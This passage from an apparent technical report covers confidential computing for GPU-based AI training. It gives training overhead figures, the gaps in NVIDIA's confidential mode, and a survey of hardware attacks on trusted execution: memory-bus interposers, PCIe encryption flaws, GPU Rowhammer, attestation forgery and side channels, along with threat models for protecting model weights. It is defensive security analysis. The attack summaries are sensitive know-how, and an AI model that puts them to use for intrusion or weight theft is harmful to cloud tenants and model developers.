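Training uses the links between GPUs more heavily than most inference does. Verma and Drean tested two models with two methods. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of their own company's. Here, all the results are expressed as extra time for the same work:

| Training job | Hardware | Extra time | Source |
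|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 H200s | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 48% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 B300s | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 42% | Verma and Drean |
| 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
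| 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200s | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |

LoRA slows down more because it does less computation per step but still needs many of the same launches and exchanges. Asad and Grunseid summarize their training overhead as 10% to 13%, a range that excludes their 24% result. The published results do not list batch sizes, which matter because a larger batch gives the GPUs more computation between exchanges. Verma and Drean also ran each job only once in each mode.

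Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a much higher figure in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. On four GPUs, protection made training steps take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. They measured this with encryption programs they wrote themselves and ran on the GPUs, not with NVIDIA's product, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs.

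The study is still useful for explaining where the cost comes from. In a ring all-reduce among *n* GPUs, each GPU handles 4(*n* − 1) encryptions and decryptions. If a training step contains *k* of these operations, the total is:

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

On four GPUs, the image-recognition network ResNet-50 needs 5 operations per step, for a total of 60, while GPT-2-XL needs 142, for a total of 1,704. Sending the gradients in larger groups reduces *k*. When Lee and colleagues increased the group size from 44 MB to about 430 MB, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell from 41.6 times to about 3 times. Developers could try the same change on real confidential GPUs, where each exchange also has a fixed overhead.

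### What large training runs need

An AI developer training a large model needs many GPUs, fast connections between them, network cards to link servers, and a way to save progress. Hypervisor prototypes such as GEVisor offer little of this, and commercial products provide only part of it:

| Feature | Research prototypes | NVIDIA's products in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several GPUs | GEVisor supports only one | Up to eight in one virtual machine |
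| Direct transfers between GPUs | HIX does not support them | Yes, unencrypted on Hopper and encrypted on Blackwell |
| Direct transfers between a network card and a GPU | HIX does not support them | Blocked in the B200 system tested |
| Checkpoints | GEVisor and HIX leave storage to the application | Bounce buffer, followed by encryption in the virtual machine |

The eight-GPU limit is per server, and a cloud may offer fewer, as with Google's single-H100 machine type. On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode requires NVIDIA driver version 570 or later. This mode lets training jobs use NVLink at full speed, but someone who could tap the NVLink wires or switches could read the gradients.

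Network cards are the most serious gap for large training runs. AI data centres normally use GPUDirect RDMA to move data directly between network cards and GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks it. Data then has to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU. In the earlier example, this route added at least 2.5 seconds to each training step, unless the servers could do other work at the same time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers.

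TDISP could remove this detour if both the GPU and the network card supported it, because the virtual machine could then admit both devices. Larger NVLink systems could also reduce the need for network cards, and VentureBeat describes encryption across a whole rack of 72 GPUs in NVIDIA's Rubin generation. But developers of the largest models use many racks, so they would still need a protected network.

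Checkpoints are saved copies of a training run that let it continue after a failure. For the 70-billion-weight model, a checkpoint could be 840 GB, with a four-byte copy and two four-byte running averages for each weight. If eight GPUs each copied an equal share to the CPU at 10 GB per second, this would take about 10 seconds, compared with 2 seconds at normal speed. That is a small delay if the developer saves a checkpoint once an hour.

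The checkpoint then stays secret only if the virtual machine encrypts it before it reaches the host's disks. Ordinary disk encryption does not stop the host from replacing the whole disk with an older copy, which could undo part of the training without the developer noticing. To detect this, the developer would need to keep a record of the latest checkpoint somewhere the host cannot change it.

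## Attacks on the hardware that isolation trusts

All these designs trust some hardware and firmware without checking it. A small, proven hypervisor gives little protection if an attacker can read the memory chips or change a bit inside the GPU.

| | GEVisor | HIX | Honeycomb | NVIDIA's confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Trusted, including its microcode | Trusted, with new functions | Trusted, including SEV-SNP | Trusted, including TDX or SEV-SNP |
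| Computer's firmware | Trusted | Measurement covers the routing it set up | Trusted only on servers without a protected MMIO path | Not trusted |
| GPU and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted; GPU enclave measures the firmware | Trusted; GPU checks the firmware's signature | Trusted; GPU checks the firmware's signature |
| GPU memory | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Link to the GPU | Trusted; nothing encrypted | Data encrypted, commands not | Data encrypted; MMIO path assumed safe | Not trusted; traffic encrypted |
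| Physical attacks | Excluded | Excluded | SEV-SNP excludes them | Covered on the link, excluded inside the GPU's package |

GEVisor assumes the most, including a cooperative cloud provider. It also trusts the firmware of Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller in the chipset. Wu and colleagues concede that protection with extended page tables (EPT) is "weaker" than encrypting the link.

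NVIDIA's mode assumes less about the link, but its assumptions are somewhat inconsistent. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the mode's threat model includes an attacker who may have physical access to the host, tap the link, and replace the GPU's firmware. But the mode depends on a confidential virtual machine, and Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude physical attacks on the main memory that holds that machine.

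### Reading the memory bus

In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the computer. The Hacker News reported the cost of one, Battering RAM. The times for the other two come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an employee of Ritual, a company building a network of confidential machines.

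| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Access | Physical | Physical | Physical, plus control of the operating system |
| Equipment | $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Not given | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used in current servers |
| What the attackers obtained | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory | SGX signing key | Intel keys for SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

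Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

When server processors encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so someone watching the bus can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. SGX on older personal computers used a stronger method that did not have this weakness, but it could protect at most 512 MB. Intel gave up that method to protect up to 1 TB.

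With the Intel key from TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false report about any software on any machine, and they used this to defeat GPU attestation as well. A confidential GPU service gives its user one report about the CPU and another about the GPU. The researchers forged the CPU report and used a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as the GPU report. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

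This resembles the cuckoo attack that Weiser and Werner described for SGXIO. The researchers did not need to break NVIDIA's keys, because no trustworthy evidence linked the GPU's report to the machine the user was using. Including the GPU's report in the data that the CPU signs, as Patidar and colleagues' rental cloud does, would not stop an operator who can forge the CPU's signature.

An EPT-based monitor such as GEVisor would leave its users more exposed to these attacks. EPT does not stop a probe, and GEVisor's buffers are unencrypted, so an attacker would not have to look for patterns in encrypted values.

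After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks and that it did not plan to issue vulnerability numbers. It recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as extra protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later TEE.fail attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, for the same reason. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

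Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption. Processors already in servers will therefore stay vulnerable to TEE.fail for as long as they are in use.

### Flaws in link encryption

In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws in IDE, the standard for encrypting PCI Express traffic. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describes their possible effects:

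| Flaw | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| The receiver may not detect reordered or repeated packets | It uses old data |
| Two requests can share a tag after one of them times out | A reply goes to the wrong security context |
| Old writes can survive when a device changes owner | A write from the previous virtual machine takes effect in the next one |

Intel employees found the flaws. To exploit them, an attacker would need physical access to the link or privileged control of the host's software. The advisories do not describe a working attack or its cost.

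Intel (2025) and AMD both rate the flaws 1.8 out of 10. *CVE-2025-9614* (2025), a page from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists 6.5 for the third flaw, but on an older version of the scale, where Intel's score is 3.0. The higher score may be more realistic for confidential computing, because the attack requires privileges that an attacker is unlikely to have elsewhere but that a hostile host already has.

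CERT lists Intel and AMD processors as affected and NVIDIA's products as unaffected. The standards body has issued a correction. Intel has published guidance and recommends the first production release of TDX Connect as a further defence. NVIDIA systems that still use bounce buffers encrypt their data separately, so the flaws matter mainly for the direct path that is due to replace those buffers.

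EPT would not protect against these flaws, and an attacker with a probe on GEVisor's unencrypted link would not need to exploit them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites earlier studies that reconstructed neural networks by monitoring memory and PCI Express buses.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Wu and colleagues trust GPU memory because it is usually in the same package as the processor and hard to tap. That is true of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in data-centre GPUs, but many workstation GPUs, and the TITAN Black on which GEVisor ran, have separate memory chips on the circuit board.

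An attacker can also corrupt GPU memory without touching it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory cells so often that bits change in neighbouring rows, which may belong to someone else. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU, where it caused eight flips. Later attacks caused many more, according to figures that Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, collected:

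| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged an AI model |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, with error correction on |

These attacks need no special equipment, only permission to run programs on the GPU.

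One flip can be enough to ruin a model. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that GPUHammer reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 1% with a single flip. Suppose a weight is 0.5, stored as a 16-bit floating-point number. Its five exponent bits are 01110, or 14, and the format subtracts 15 from this to get the power of two:

2^(14 − 15) = 0.5

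If the first exponent bit changes from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30:

2^(30 − 15) = 32,768

The weight is now 65,536 times too large, and it can swamp the other numbers in the calculation.

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised users to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the GPU repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two. If three bits are wrong, the GPU can change the block to another wrong value without reporting an error.

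GPUThor caused more bit flips than error-correcting code (ECC) memory could correct. On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until the GPU is reset. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, as in an earlier study of cloud GPUs, the GPU would be unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day.

They also took control of the host by changing the GPU's page tables. Preparation took four days and the final attack less than two minutes. Most of the usable errors worked only with the IOMMU off. With both ECC and the IOMMU on, the attack depended on the one undetected triple-bit error they found. The attack is possible under those conditions, but a single error on one card is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

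Of the four GPU models tested, the paper demonstrates the takeover with ECC on for only one, the A6000. The other three were rented from a cloud provider that did not offer the option to turn on ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, however, reports the takeover with ECC on for all four.

According to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared scientific computing, NVIDIA responded by recommending that users use ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor errors, and choose data-centre GPUs where security matters more. A driver update cannot fully solve the problem. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the HBM2, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tested, and GPUHammer found none on an A100 with HBM2e. None of these tests covered the H100 or B200, so the results are encouraging but do not show whether those GPUs are safe.

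An EPT-based monitor would not protect against bit flips inside the GPU, and Honeycomb's stronger checks might not either. Honeycomb's monitor intercepts every write to the GPU's page tables, but a Rowhammer flip changes a table without writing to it. Its validator confirms that a GPU program uses only permitted addresses, but a flip could make a permitted address map to another user's page.

NVIDIA's confidential mode protects against other customers more simply, by giving the whole GPU to one virtual machine. Untrusted programs that a customer runs inside that virtual machine could still attack.

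### What the IOMMU lets through

One of GPUBreach's developers told The Hacker News (2026) that the attacker gained control of the GPU's memory and then exploited bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) confirms that this works with the IOMMU enabled. An IOMMU limits where the GPU can write but doesn't check the data. The driver has to share some memory with the GPU, and false data there could presumably trigger one of the driver's bugs.

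EPT would help in this case because the CPU would still block the hijacked operating system from reading an enclave's buffers. But the GPU needs access to those buffers, so an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables might read them by DMA.

By default, recent NVIDIA drivers let GPU programs directly access a host process's ordinary memory. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues used this access to take control of host programs, including the AI framework PyTorch, from code running on the GPU. The attack requires either a bug in a GPU program or permission to run one's own. They reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025 and built a defence that restricts the GPU to memory the host program meant to share, with negligible slowdown.

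EPT would not stop this attack either, because the GPU makes the accesses. SGX would still keep the GPU out of an enclave's own pages. In a confidential virtual machine that uses TDISP, malicious GPU code could threaten the rest of the virtual machine unless the operating system restricted the GPU.

### Faults in processors and firmware

The CPU has also proved vulnerable, even to attackers without physical access. The BREAKFAST attack used only software to switch off the IOMMU's protection on AMD processors. In February 2025, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed that a weak check of AMD's microcode signatures let an attacker load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. In August 2025, Intel disclosed a fault in the memory subsystem of some Xeon 6 processors that could give an attacker extra privileges when SGX or TDX was in use.

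In August 2026, Intel disclosed another fault in Xeon 6, which an attacker in system management mode could use against TDX. Intel rated both faults as high severity. Unlike the memory-bus attacks, they can be fixed on existing machines with microcode updates, which Intel has released.

GEVisor would be more exposed than TDX to an attacker in system management mode because it trusts the firmware that runs in that mode. Attacking TDX from the same position requires a fault in the processor.

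BadAML attacks a confidential virtual machine through the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that the host supplies these tables and the virtual machine's kernel runs code contained in them. That code can read and write the machine's private memory. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP. Measuring the tables would let a user detect a change, but the article reports that Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values to compare the measurements with.

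A monitor below the kernel would help here because the malicious code runs with the kernel's privileges, and the monitor can use extended page tables (EPT) or an equivalent to deny the kernel access to a GPU buffer.

None of these attacks breaks a GPU's firmware, but that is weak evidence that the firmware is sound, because NVIDIA keeps most of it closed and outsiders can examine it only indirectly. A serious firmware flaw would make all the designs in the table at the start of this section vulnerable, and EPT could not contain it inside the GPU.

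### Side channels

TEE.fail also demonstrated a side channel in practice. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's key by watching a single signing operation, without decrypting any memory. They also recovered a signing key from an SEV-SNP virtual machine running OpenSSL, a standard encryption library. The code was "constant-time", meaning it was written so that its timing would not depend on the key, but the attack still worked because the pattern of encrypted values depended on the key.

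AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which blocks the software version of this attack but not a probe on the bus. A trusted monitor beneath the hypervisor could give similar protection, but it wouldn't stop a bus probe either. Such leaks can also expose AI models. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used them to extract model weights.

### When excluding physical attacks is reasonable

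Intel and AMD argue that the data centre, not the processor, has to provide physical security. Intel advises users to check how well the machines they trust are physically protected. No processor can resist every attack by someone with unlimited access to it, and Intel has published the limits of its server encryption since 2021. But the argument holds only if whoever controls the building is not the adversary.

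For a tenant renting from a large cloud, this is often reasonable. An outsider would have to get past guards, cameras and several layers of access control. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes the physical protection at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust. An employee with access could carry out the attack in minutes, but would risk being caught to get perhaps one customer's data. Confidential computing would still protect the tenant against the more likely threats of a hacked host or an administrator working remotely.

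The tenant also has to know that the machine really is in that cloud. The Ritual employee's article gives these differences:

| Cloud | Does attestation identify the operator? |
|---|---|
| Google, virtual machines with TDX or SEV-SNP | No |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes |
| Amazon Nitro | Yes, but Amazon's own system signs the report |

A tenant who starts a machine through its own Google account has evidence besides the attestation report of where the machine is. The tenant's customers may have only the report, which someone with a stolen Intel key could forge. Intel has designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement identifying the processors it owns, but the tools for it were not available when the article appeared.

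Governments are harder for this tenant to defend against. According to the article, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and can forbid the provider to tell the customer. The article argues that a government could combine a cloud's control of the machine with keys from the processor's manufacturer. It acknowledges that this is partly speculative, since it depends on Intel and AMD keeping those keys.

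The exclusion is much less reasonable for a developer who places valuable model weights in a third party's data centre. The operator has physical access to the machine, plenty of time and no guards to avoid. The weights may also be worth millions of times more than a $1,000 interposer.

Developers can send weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. With an Intel key from any one vulnerable server, the operator could forge an attestation report for an unprotected machine, receive the decryption key, and copy the weights. The operator would not have to attack the server that runs the model, and the GPU's protection would not help because the weights would never need to reach a confidential GPU.

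Chuang and colleagues suggest checking the machine's location or accepting only listed processors in secure places. A list would stop a forged report that used another processor's key, but not an operator who tampered with a listed server. An ownership endorsement would only confirm that the operator owns the machine. To prevent such tampering, the developer would also need physical control, such as its own locked cage, guards and inspections.

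GEVisor would leave this developer worse off, because an operator with a suitable probe could record the whole model as it loads, without forging anything. Wu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the cloud provider is cooperative.
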